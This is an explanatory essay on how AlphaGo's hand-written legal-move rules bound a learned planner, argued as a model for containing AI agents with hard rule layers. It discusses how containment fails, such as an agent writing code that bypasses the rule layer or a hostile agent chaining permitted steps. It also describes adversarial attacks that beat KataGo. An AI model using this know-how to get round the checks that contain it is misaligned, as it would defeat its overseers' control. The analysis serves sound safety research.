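# Hard Rules Around a Learned Planner: AlphaGo's Legal-Move Search as a Model for Limiting What AI Agents Can Do

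## What does it mean to put hard rules around a learned planner?

AlphaGo is a program that plays the board game Go, built by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional at the full-sized game. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo chose its moves. It used neural networks to evaluate moves and positions. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts. AlphaGo's policy network gave each move in a position a probability, and its value network estimated who would win from that position. The networks learned most of this judgement from about 29 million positions in human games and many more from games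 AlphaGo played against itself, and the designers wrote very little of it by hand.

People wrote the rules of Go into AlphaGo as ordinary code instead of having it learn them. AlphaGo uses its learned weights to rank only the moves that this code allows. If the weights in both networks were replaced with random numbers, AlphaGo would play very badly, but all its moves would still be legal.

That separation has attracted people who have little interest in Go. An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files and spending money. Nobody can yet tell from an agent's weights what goals or values its training has produced. If hand-written code could limit what the agent can do, as the rules of Go do for AlphaGo, the contents of its weights might matter less.

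### States, actions and values

The terms for discussing this come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system uses rewards to learn which actions to take. A drive home from work with a navigation device can illustrate them.

The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as being at this junction at this time of day. An *action* is something the driver can do there, such as turning left. The *reward* is a number that scores what happens, which here can be minus one for every minute on the road. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so a driver who turns left at this junction nine evenings in ten is following a policy. The *value* of a state is the total reward to expect from there on under some policy, so a junction twenty minutes from home has a value of minus twenty. A *planner* is a program that works out where several actions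 in a row would lead before it picks one, as the device does when it compares whole routes. To do this, it needs a description of which state follows each action, which for the device is its map. A *learned planner* is a planner whose scores for states or actions come from a trained network.

In Go, the state is the board and whose turn it is. The reward is zero until the game ends, then plus one for a win and minus one for a loss, so the value of a position is the expected result of the game from there. Silver and colleagues write A(s) for the legal actions in state s and define a policy as a probability distribution over only those actions, so a policy cannot assign any probability to an illegal move.

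An agent's *action space* is everything it could output before any rule applies. Its *permitted set* is the part of the action space that the rules allow in the current state. The *rule layer* is the hand-written program that narrows the first to the second. In chess, the two sets differ greatly in size. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program whose network has 4,672 outputs for chess moves. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves.

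### Pricing an action and removing it

Suppose a navigation device could save a driver twelve minutes by routing them the wrong way down a one-way street. The device's maker has two ways to try to prevent this.

One way to enforce the rule is to put a penalty in the reward, say ten points for any route that breaks it. But the illegal route gains 12 points from the time it saves, so it still comes out two points ahead and the device recommends it. A penalty of 20 would work on this street but fail on the next one, where the shortcut saves 25 minutes. The other way is to delete the wrong-way direction from the map. Then no route can include it, however much time the shortcut would save, because the device never weighs that saving against anything.

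A *soft constraint* lowers the score of an action that breaks a rule, while a *hard constraint* excludes the action however highly the agent scores it. Let Q(a) be the agent's score for action a, let c(a) be 1 if the action breaks the rule and 0 otherwise, and let λ be the size of the penalty. Under the soft constraint, the agent picks the action with the highest Q(a) − λc(a), so it picks a forbidden action whenever that action's score exceeds the best permitted action's by more than λ. Under the hard constraint, it picks the permitted action with the highest Q(a).

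The penalty has a further weakness when the planner is learned, because Q is an estimate. If the network wrongly estimates that the shortcut saves twelve minutes, a penalty of ten fails just as it would if the saving were real. Whether the penalty works therefore depends on the accuracy of the component it is meant to restrain. And a planner that searches thousands of options for the highest score tends to pick options its network overrates.

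Often the penalty applies only during training, so it can affect later decisions only through what the network learned. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, warn that a network may not obey knowledge that its designers wrote into the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Networks that spread probability over possible outputs can put some of it on outputs that break the rules. *LUDOBENCH* (2026) gives an idea of how often language models break rules. This benchmark gives them positions from the board game Ludo, explains the rules in words and asks for a move. DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku chose illegal moves less than 1% of the time, while the small model Qwen-2.5-7B did so about 40% of the time. Averages can also hide where errors are concentrated. Qwen-Plus erred in 4% of positions overall but in 43% of those where the dice would carry a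 piece past the finishing square.

These models are old, and I expect current ones do better. But even with a 1% chance of an illegal move each turn, the chance of at least one in sixty turns is about 45%, assuming errors are independent.

AlphaZero sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest so that they sum to one. This step is called a *mask*. If the network gives 0.5 to an illegal move and 0.3 and 0.2 to two legal ones, the mask turns these into 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The legal moves keep their proportions, and the network has no effect on which moves the mask removes. Language models can be restricted in the same way. In *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) mention algorithms that steer a model's output so that it always fits a given grammar.

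*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of adding a rule layer to a language model. In a chess contest for language models, 78% of the defeats of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash came from illegal moves. The researchers had the same model write a checking program that rejected any illegal move and prompted the model for another. They refined the program using feedback from the game until the errors stopped. In new test runs on 145 text-based games, with ten runs of up to 1,000 steps per game, every move was legal.

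However, a language model wrote the checker behind that result, and the evidence that the checker is right consists of test runs. The constraint is hard in that any move the checker rejects is blocked, whatever score the model gave it. But the checker may contain mistakes, and it would enforce those as strictly as the correct rules.

Hard rules aren't always desirable. An ambulance driver may have good reason to go the wrong way down a one-way street, which a route planner can allow if it penalizes that route but not if it deletes the road from its map. The roboticist Leslie Kaelbling makes a related point in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, that formal rules lose accuracy in subjects with many exceptions. Hard constraints suit rules that have no exceptions, or whose exceptions can be listed in advance. The rules of Go meet this condition, which is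 partly why AlphaGo is such a clear example.

### The containment argument

The proposal to contain an agent in this way can be set out as an argument:

1. The agent affects the world only through its actions.
2. A rule layer outside the learned parts fixes the permitted set, and only actions in that set take effect.
3. So no values that the agent has learned can produce an action outside the permitted set.
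4. If every permitted action is tolerable, the agent is contained.

Step 3 makes the approach appealing because it holds for all possible weights. Nobody has to inspect the network, understand it or trust the people who trained it, since even a network trained to lose on purpose is limited to the same set of moves as one trained to win.

*Ultraconstructive Model Theory via Bounded Adversarial Finite Structures* (2026), a logic paper, proves a version of this step for its own system. Two players, Devil and God, exchange challenges and replies about a mathematical structure, and a symbolic judge (a program that applies explicit rules) issues the verdicts. If neural networks take over the players' choices, every verdict remains valid as long as the networks select only from the legal challenges and replies and leave the verdicts to the judge and its fixed checks. The networks can change which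 positions the players explore, and so how quickly the system reaches an answer, or whether it reaches one within its budget. The proof takes a few lines and assumes nothing about training. The guarantee would lapse if a network could also determine whether its own move was legal, which is why premise 2 places the rule layer outside the learned parts.

The conclusion is only about the agent's conduct, since the rule layer doesn't change its values. An agent whose training has left it with bad aims will choose whichever permitted action serves them best. "Tolerable" in premise 4 therefore has to cover the permitted action that a hostile agent would pick. It also has to cover combinations of permitted actions, since steps that are harmless individually can do harm in sequence.

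In Go, the premises take almost no work to establish. AlphaGo affects the game only by making one move per turn, the rules are short and complete, and the worst a legal move can do is lose the game. If an agent has an email account and access to a company's payment system, someone has to show that all its effects pass through channels the rule layer monitors, that the permitted actions can be written down, and that an ill-meaning agent could do nothing intolerable within them. Later sections test each premise.

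### Kautz's label, and who made this about safety

Researchers call the combination of neural networks with explicit rules and symbols *neuro-symbolic AI*. The computer scientist Henry Kautz classified these systems by how the two parts connect, putting the subordinate part in brackets. AlphaGo is his example of Symbolic[Neural]. A symbolic search procedure controls the system and calls neural networks as subroutines, one to recommend moves and one to assess positions. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of methods for generating computer programs, spells the label Symbolic[Neuro] and calls AlphaGo the canonical case.

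Kautz's scheme also includes the reverse arrangement, Neural[Symbolic], in which a network calls a symbolic tool, as when a chatbot runs code to do a calculation. The order matters a good deal for containment, because a network that can call a tool to check the rules may not call it. Chiatti and colleagues observe that the reliability of language models with tools depends on which tool the model selects and how it uses the result, and that both steps are often brittle. However, Kautz's label only identifies which part is in charge, and a symbolic search can't guarantee legal moves if its list of moves comes from a learned component.

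Silver and colleagues set out to build a strong Go program, and they gave AlphaGo the rules because it needed them to play. The AlphaZero paper includes perfect knowledge of the rules under "Domain Knowledge", a list of the help the program received from people, and presents the list's shortness as an achievement. The designers included the rules to help the program, and it was other people who saw them as a restraint.

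Of those other papers, the one by Chiatti and colleagues comes closest to this reading. They rate AI systems partly on the assurances the systems provide, and they credit the rules of the game with keeping AlphaGo from using strategies that break them. They rank this assurance below that of AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics. AlphaProof's proofs go through Lean, a program that checks every step, so its answers are assured to be correct, whereas AlphaGo's rules ensure only that a move is legal, not that it is good. Chiatti and colleagues do not suggest that rules of this kind could contain a general agent.

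Other researchers have applied the idea to domain-specific agents. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that learned safeguards can make unsafe actions less likely but can never guarantee their absence, while symbolic guardrails can provide that guarantee for the specific requirements they enforce. The paper starts by questioning whether symbolic guardrails cover the requirements that come up in practice and whether they make an agent less able to complete its tasks.

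Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued since 2019 that systems built on human insight keep losing to systems that rely on search, learning and more computing power. He told Nature in 2025 that adding a manually crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake." AlphaZero supports his argument as far as strategy goes, since it dropped the handcrafted knowledge of earlier chess programs and beat the strongest of them. But it kept the handwritten rules. Sutton's argument is also about what makes a system capable, and someone who wants to contain an agent may accept a less capable one. Belle and Marcus raise a more relevant concern. They favour adding symbolic parts but do not expect this to be a "magic solution for trustworthiness", because some of the harms that matter are hard to state formally, and a rule layer can enforce only what somebody has managed to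 state.

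## How does AlphaGo keep every move legal?

AlphaGo searches possible continuations of the game and plays the first move its search tried most often. Hand-written rules generate every move in those continuations, so the networks can score moves but can't add any. A short proof shows that this keeps AlphaGo's moves legal.

### Searching a game too large to search

A typical Go position allows about 250 moves, and a typical game lasts about 150 moves. That gives roughly 250^150 possible games, too many for any computer to go through. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) examines a small sample instead. It builds a tree whose nodes are positions and whose edges are the moves between them. The root node is the position on the real board. The tree grows through repeated simulations, each following one line of play down from the root.

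The networks help the search choose which sequences of moves to examine. The policy network's probabilities pick out a human expert's move about 57% of the time, and they let the search concentrate on a handful of the 250 legal moves. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), a study of AlphaZero under altered rules of chess, compares such probabilities to a "first glance" at the board. The value network lets the search stop after some moves instead of playing the game to its end.

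MCTS is older than AlphaGo and had its first success in Go around 2005, according to OpenSpiel's *alpha zero*, the documentation for a library of game-playing algorithms. Standard MCTS uses no neural networks. It evaluates a position by playing random moves to the end of the game, and it initially treats all moves as equally promising. A program that works this way plays legal moves even though it has learned nothing. AlphaGo kept the tree search but changed how position values and initial move preferences are calculated.

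### One simulation, step by step

Each edge of the tree represents a move a in a position s and stores three numbers. P(s,a) is the move's prior probability from the policy network. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have passed through the edge. Q(s,a) is the average evaluation of the positions those simulations reached, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

A simulation begins with *selection*. Starting at the root, the program follows the edge with the highest Q(s,a) + u(s,a), then does the same at the next position, until it reaches the edge of the tree. The second term is a bonus proportional to P(s,a)/(1 + N(s,a)). In full, Silver and colleagues give it as

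u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)),

where N(s) is the total number of visits to all the edges leaving s, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. A move that the policy network rates highly starts with a large bonus, which shrinks as visits to it accumulate. Meanwhile the square root slowly raises the bonus of moves that the search has been ignoring. Early on, the choice mostly follows the policy network's first impression, and later it mostly follows Q.

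In the next step, *expansion*, the program adds the new position to the tree, gets the legal moves there from the rule program, and creates one edge for each. The new edges start with no visits, and the policy network supplies their priors.

In the *evaluation* step, the program estimates how good the new position is. The 2016 AlphaGo averages two estimates. One comes from the value network. The other comes from a *rollout*, in which a small, fast network plays both sides to the end of the game and the rule program works out who won. The fast network predicts expert moves only 24% of the time, but it takes 2 microseconds per move, while the policy network takes 3 milliseconds.

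Finally, in the *backup*, the program carries the result back up the path, adding one visit to each edge and setting the edge's Q to the average of all the results that have passed through it. At each level, the program accounts for whose turn it is, since a good result for one player is bad for the other.

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move at the root with the most visits. The visit count is less sensitive to outliers than Q, the move's average value, which can be high by luck when a move has only two or three visits.

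AlphaGo's strength depends heavily on search. Silver and colleagues compared versions of the program on the Elo scale, where a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of games. The full program on a single machine scored 2,890, while a version that played from the policy network without searching scored 1,517. The search simulations depend on the rule program to work out what follows from each move, so the rule program makes AlphaGo stronger as well as restricting its moves.

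### AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo's first successor, AlphaGo Zero. They dropped the human games used to train AlphaGo and trained AlphaGo Zero entirely on games against itself, starting from random weights. They also replaced the separate policy and value networks with a single network that had two outputs, and removed the rollouts. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

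The 2016 AlphaGo networks received 48 grids of information about the position, one of which marked the moves that were legal and did not fill the player's own *eyes*. An eye is an empty point surrounded by a player's stones. Filling one is legal but usually a blunder, because eyes keep a group of stones safe from capture. AlphaGo Zero's network receives only the stones in the last eight positions and the colour of the player to move, which is not always enough to tell whether a move is legal. Go forbids repeating an earlier position, and under some versions of this rule that position may be much more than eight moves back. Checking for such a repeat therefore takes code that keeps a record of the whole game.

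The other change is that AlphaGo Zero excludes no legal moves. According to Silver and colleagues, all earlier programs had a rule against filling one's own eyes. AlphaGo Zero's rule layer contains only the rules of Go, with no advice on how to play, so the network had to learn that filling its own eyes is a bad idea.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Because those games can end in draws, its value output estimates the expected result instead of the probability of winning. The search stayed essentially the same. To move from Go to chess, its designers replaced the rule program, adapted the network's inputs and outputs to the new board, and retrained it.

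### Where the rules enter the search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, name three places where AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero use the rules. The rule program works out the position that follows a move, including any captures (*state transitions*). It also supplies the legal moves at every node of the tree (*available actions*) and recognizes the *end of the game*, so that no simulation continues past checkmate. Their own program, MuZero, learns a substitute for all three, and a later section considers how that affects the guarantee that moves are legal.

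The rules have a further use, which is scoring. When a simulation reaches a finished game, the rule program supplies the result, and the search uses that result in place of the network's estimate. The same happens at the end of every training game. The rule program returns an outcome z of +1, 0 or −1, and training adjusts the weights θ to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

Here v is the network's estimate of the result, p is its move probabilities, and π is each move's share of the search visits. The first term pulls v towards the actual result, the second pulls p towards π, and the last keeps the weights small.

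The hand-written rules also define AlphaZero's goal. Nobody had to describe good play or rate positions, because a win is defined exactly and computed by the code. Even in Go, defining a win took some decisions. Human scoring methods are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so AlphaGo Zero trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring, although its matches used Chinese rules. In chess, AlphaZero's designers cut off very long training games and counted them as draws.

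A general agent's rule layer does not define the agent's objective. A rule that an agent may email only addresses inside the company restricts its actions, but does not specify what the emails should accomplish. The agent's goal comes from its training and instructions, and no code exists that could compute the true score of the finished work. AlphaGo combines a hard limit on actions with an exact, hand-written objective, so someone who copies only the limit should not expect the benefits of the objective.

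### How the mask works in chess

A neural network has a fixed number of outputs, but the number of legal moves changes from position to position. The usual solution is to give the network an output for every possible move and discard the outputs for moves that are illegal in the current position.

Silver and colleagues gave AlphaZero's chess network 4,672 outputs, 73 for each of the board's 64 squares. Each output stands for one way to move a piece from that square. Of the 73, 56 are moves of one to seven squares in one of eight directions, which cover every piece but the knight. Another 8 are knight's moves, and the last 9 are for pawns that reach the far side and become something other than a queen. A typical position has only about 35 legal moves, so more than 99% of the outputs stand for moves that are illegal in that position. Some could never be legal, such as moving seven squares left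 from the left-hand edge.

If p(a) is the network's probability for move a and A(s) is the set of legal moves, the mask gives the prior

P(s,a) = p(a) / (sum of p(b) over all b in A(s)) for a in A(s), and 0 for every other move.

The mask removes fewer illegal moves in Go than in shogi. Go has 362 outputs (one for each of the 361 points and one for passing) and about 250 legal moves, while shogi has 11,259 outputs.

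Training sets the target probability of every illegal move to zero, so a well-trained network puts little probability on illegal moves. The mask matters most at the start of training, when a chess network may put nearly all its probability on them.

If the draws are independent, drawing again after every illegal choice gives exactly the same probabilities as masking. Silver and colleagues used this method in 2016 to choose random moves for the value network's training positions. Their program picked one of the 361 points at random and repeated the draw until the move was legal. Redrawing takes longer when more of the probability is on illegal moves. With 60% on illegal moves, it takes 2.5 draws on average to get a legal one, and with 99.9% it takes a thousand. But this method only requires checking each proposed action, not listing all the permitted ones. That matters for language models,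 which have too many possible outputs to list.

### A worked example

Suppose it is AlphaGo's turn and there are four candidate moves. One of them, K, would recapture a stone in a way that brings back the previous position, which the *ko* rule forbids. The policy network happens to like it:

| Move | Raw probability | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| K (illegal) | 0.60 | 0 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.3 |
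| C | 0.08 | 0.2 |

The probabilities of the three legal moves add up to 0.40, so the mask divides each by 0.40. Suppose also that the value network scores the positions after A, B and C at −0.8, 0 and +0.6 from AlphaGo's side. Move A, the legal move with the highest probability from the policy network, therefore leads to the position with the lowest value.

To keep the arithmetic short, let the constant in the bonus be 1, let every visit to a given move return the same value, and let unvisited moves have a Q of 0. The root's visit count starts at 1 because otherwise the first bonuses would all be zero. The table shows each move's score, Q plus bonus, at the start of each simulation.

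| Simulation | A | B | C | Move followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.42 | 0.28 | B |
| 3 | −0.37 | 0.26 | 0.35 | C |
| 4 | −0.30 | 0.30 | 0.80 | C |
| 5 | −0.24 | 0.34 | 0.75 | C |
| 6 | −0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 | C |

In the first simulation every Q is zero, so the search tries A, the move with the highest prior. The result is −0.8, and A's score falls sharply. In the second simulation the root count is 2, so B's bonus is 0.3 × √2 = 0.42, which puts B ahead. The third simulation tries C and returns +0.6, and C keeps the highest score from then on. A and B end with one visit each and C with four, so AlphaGo plays C, although the policy network had ranked it last.

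If the sign of every value were reversed, as if someone had trained the value network to lose, A would return +0.8 on the first visit. Its score at the second simulation would be 0.8 + 0.5 × √2/2 = 1.15, against 0.42 for B, and at the sixth it would still lead, 1.00 to 0.73. All six visits would go to A, so AlphaGo would play A, the worst legal move.

The search never visits K in either run because the tree contains no edge for it, and running more simulations would not change that. If the reversed run continued, the growing bonus would lead the search to visit B for the first time in the eleventh simulation, and eventually C, but never K.

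Removing K's edge from the tree matters more than setting its prior to zero, because a zero prior only lowers K's score, which makes it a soft constraint, while removing the edge is a hard one. Suppose a programmer set the prior to zero but left the edge in the tree. K would get no bonus, and its Q would be 0 until it was visited, so its total score would be 0. That would never have been the highest score in the first run. But suppose AlphaGo were losing, and A, B and C all returned −0.8. After one visit to each, their scores in the fourth simulation would be −0.30, −0.50 and −0.60. K would then have the highest score, and the search would follow it. If the value network rated the resulting position highly, K could collect the most visits and AlphaGo would play it.

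Even without sabotage, networks sometimes choose bad legal moves, and people have beaten very strong Go programs by leading them into such mistakes.

### The proof

*Pseudo code of Alpha Zero*, a copy posted by the GitHub user erenon (2018), outlines the program in enough detail to check. When the program evaluates a position, it creates a child node for each move that the function legal_actions returns. No other line creates child nodes. For a position s with legal moves A(s), the argument is as follows.

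1. Before the first simulation, the program creates one edge at the root for each move in A(s), and no others.
2. The simulations change the numbers on the root's edges and add new edges deeper in the tree. They never add an edge at the root.
3. The program plays a move that it picks from among the root's edges.

So the move AlphaGo plays is in A(s). This holds for every possible set of weights, because the weights affect the priors and values in step 2, and step 3 picks from the same edges whatever those numbers are.

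The same reasoning applies at every other node. Each simulated position comes from a legal move in the position above it, so every line of play in the tree could occur in a real game. Both the 2016 AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero create edges only for legal moves and choose their final move from the edges at the root. Their only other option is to resign, which is also legal. AlphaGo resigns when it estimates its chance of winning at below about 10%.

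The proof barely depends on MCTS. It would also hold for a program that picked among the root's edges at random. AlphaZero does something similar during training, when it mixes random noise into the priors at the root so that it tries moves it would otherwise ignore. Exploration is often the dangerous part of reinforcement learning, because the learner has to try actions to find out that they are bad. Here, the noise can only change how much the search explores each legal move.

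Developers can also redesign the learned parts without checking legality again. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero's design. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* lists many changes from AlphaZero, including a different kind of network, separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, a lower starting score for unvisited moves and a different way to run simulations in parallel. The edges of Lc0's search tree are still the legal moves, so the proof still applies.

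If someone deleted castling from AlphaZero's rule program, AlphaZero would stop castling from its next move on, even without retraining. Its evaluations would be unreliable at first, because the network learned them from games in which both sides could castle.

### What the proof takes for granted

By this argument, AlphaGo's move is in A(s), the set of moves that the rule program returns for the position in memory. For the move to be legal on the real board, the rule program must be correct, the position in memory must match the real one, and moves must reach the board only through the search.

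The code that checks whether moves are legal must match the version of Go's rules in use. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which *The game of Go* sets out in a few numbered lines, a player may not recreate any earlier position but may play a "suicide" move that removes the player's own stones. The Go rules of the Computer Olympiad (2010), a tournament for game-playing programs, forbid suicide and have a narrower ban on repetition. A program that implements one of these rule sets correctly can therefore be wrong for the other. The developers of KataGo, an open-source Go program, warn that the Go server OGS offers "Chinese rules" but forbids every repeated position, whereas tournaments in China normally apply only the simple ko rule. A program that implements the tournament rules perfectly could submit a move that OGS rejects.

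Reusing code can also introduce errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Xiangqi Player with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes an AlphaZero-style program for xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with a component that filters the network's outputs down to the legal moves. According to the paper, this component also handles castling and en passant, which are moves in Western chess but not in xiangqi. This may just be a mistake in the write-up, but if the rule code did allow such a move, the search would consider it along with the others, and the proof would still hold, but for the wrong A(s).

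The rule program needs a correct record of the game because it checks moves only against that record. If the person relaying the opponent's moves enters a stone one point away from its actual position, AlphaGo may answer with a move that is legal in its record but impossible on the board. The record must also include enough of the game's history to apply the ko rule, because two positions with identical stones can have different legal moves depending on what came before.

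A(s) must also contain at least one action. In Go it always does, because a player may always pass. In chess, a position without legal moves is checkmate or stalemate, so the game is already over. Other rule layers can accidentally forbid every action. TensorFlow's *tf_agents.policies.utils.masked_argmax*, a function that picks the highest-scoring permitted action, returns −1 if there is none. In Python, −1 also refers to the last item in a list, so a program that doesn't check for −1 could carry out the last action in its list even though no action is permitted.

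The proof also does not guarantee that AlphaGo will produce a move. Sufficiently extreme weights could make the arithmetic fail and crash the program, and AlphaGo would then lose on time without having broken a rule. That failure is acceptable in a board game, but a program that controls something in motion may need a safe action to fall back on.

AlphaGo's networks can't place a stone directly. They receive a position and return numbers, which the rest of the program uses only as scores. The version that played Fan Hui ran on many machines, with 176 graphics processors for the networks, but a single master machine held the entire search tree. It sent positions to the other machines and got back priors, evaluations and rollout results. As long as the master treats what comes back as numbers, a corrupted network can distort its choice of move but can't make the move itself. By contrast, if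 an agent can write and run its own code, some of its outputs could change the rule program or reach the outside world without passing through it.

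## What can still go wrong when every move is legal?

A legal move can still be a bad one, so how well AlphaGo's rule layer protects against harm depends on the worst result that legal moves can lead to. In Go, the worst result is a lost game, and researchers have found ways to make some of the strongest Go programs lose repeatedly.

### A bound on harm

Suppose an agent starts in state s₀, takes action a₀, arrives in state s₁, takes action a₁, and so on. Let H be a number that measures the harm from the whole sequence. If the rule layer works as intended, the harm cannot exceed

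H_max = the maximum of H(s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) over all sequences in which every aₜ is in A(sₜ).

The maximum also covers everything an opponent, or the rest of the world, might do between the agent's actions. Like the proof that AlphaGo's moves are legal, the bound holds for any weights, but it doesn't show how likely the worst sequence is. An agent with its values reversed would aim for that sequence, even though one with good judgement may never come near it.

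For Go, let H be 1 if the program loses and 0 if it wins. H_max is then 1, and losing a game does little harm. H_max could be far higher for an agent that can make payments. A later section covers how sequences of permitted steps can do harm.

An agent can make two kinds of mistake. It makes an *error of legality* when it chooses an action outside A(s), and an *error of evaluation* when its scores are wrong and it chooses an action inside A(s) that is worse than another permitted one. The rules of Go exclude all errors of legality but no errors of evaluation. In principle a programmer could also forbid bad moves, but a rule that recognized all of them would amount to a complete solution of Go.

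### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo is far stronger than AlphaGo's human opponents were. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested whether its remaining errors of evaluation were small and hard to find. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat KataGo. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

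The adversary learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and only from its own moves, whereas AlphaZero learns by playing itself. The adversary's designers could feed any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they had no access to the weights. In ordinary tree search, the opponent is modeled as looking for good replies. The designers changed the adversary's search to draw KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network, so it could find moves that work against KataGo in particular, even if they would do badly against anyone else.

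The adversary began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full version of KataGo, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against older, weaker versions. They moved it up to the next version once it was winning more than half its games. Later in training, they also increased the amount of search KataGo used.

### The pass attack, and a rule to stop it

The first adversary learned to win by getting KataGo to pass. It secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, apparently far ahead, passed. The adversary passed too, which ended the game, and the scoring code counted the game as a win for the adversary. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo's network playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used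 to train KataGo.

The result depends on how the code counts points. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. By that method, many players would have thought KataGo had won. The version of the Tromp-Taylor rules used in these games has no such agreement, and it removes stones only from areas that are provably safe. An empty area counts for a player only if it borders no enemy stones, so a few dead stones left on the board can keep a large territory from counting. KataGo lost under rules that were among those it had trained on, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its optional features for human-style play.

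KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of the games. On average, it predicted a win by about 134 points when it was one move from losing by 86. Wang and colleagues suspect that positions like these almost never came up when KataGo played itself.

The researchers then tried to stop the attack with a hand-written rule. It sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves left outside territory it cannot lose. AlphaZero masks illegal moves in the same way, so the rule treats a premature pass, previously an evaluation error, as an illegal move. With the rule in place, the pass attack lost all 1,600 test games.

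But the rule created a new weakness. In a standoff between two opposing groups called a *seki*, whoever plays first loses stones, so the right move can be to pass. In one such position, the original KataGo passed and went on to win by 8.5 points. The version with the rule was not allowed to pass, so it played into the standoff and put itself on course to lose by 25.5. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs consistently, and it beat the version with the rule but lost to the version without it.

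Removing actions can never raise H_max, because it only removes sequences from those the maximum covers, but it can make an agent's actual results worse, as the seki positions show. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied attackers that choose which actions to take away from agents trained by self-play. In Leduc, a simplified form of poker, removing actions from a normally trained agent produced an average loss of 0.58. After further training under the same restriction, the loss grew to 2.65. An attacker chose those restrictions, so well-meant rules should usually do less damage, but designers still have to check what an agent will do when a rule removes its best option.

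### The cyclic attack

With the pass attack blocked, Wang and colleagues ran their training method again and got a different adversary. The new adversary builds a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually has several chances to save the ring but does not take them.

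| KataGo's search per move | Extra passing rule? | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 95.7% of 1,052 games |
| 4,096 visits | No | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| 1 million visits | No | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million visits | No | 72% of 50 games |

A visit is one simulation of the tree search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human at a few hundred visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the last two percentages could each be off by about ten points, but even the lower end would be a very bad record for a program that strong.

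The adversary ranked as a novice on a public Go server, and amateurs beat it. But people can copy its strategy. A Go expert on the team studied its games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the KGS server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

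KataGo's network misjudges whether the ring is safe. In most games it estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. KataGo's developer has suggested that the network learned to judge a group's safety from small areas of the board, a method that fails on large rings. The weakness is not unique to KataGo. Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other programs that the best humans almost never beat.

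Every move in these games was legal, on both sides. A flawless rule layer would not have changed a single result.

### Attempts to fix the network

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training against the repaired network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

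*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. By May 2024 KataGo had received more than twice as much of the special training, but the researchers still produced an adversary, using a larger, longer ring, that won 56% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

They also found an attack that uses no ring, against the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then needs to capture one back. The *superko* rule, which forbids any move that recreates an earlier position, blocks the recapture, and a dead group of the adversary's stones comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched more. One of the network's inputs marks the moves that superko currently forbids, and the rule program enforced the ban correctly. KataGo lost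 because it failed to predict how the ban would affect it a few moves later. Accurate information about which moves are legal now is evidently not enough for a planner to predict what the rules will prevent later.

The second defence was to alternate training over nine rounds. The researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo could usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it had at least 16 visits. But the last adversary, which was trained for longer than the others, won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits. Training that adversary took about a quarter of the computing power used to train the final KataGo. The successive attacks look similar to a human player and are about equally easy for one to stop, but learning to stop one attack did not teach the network to stop the next.

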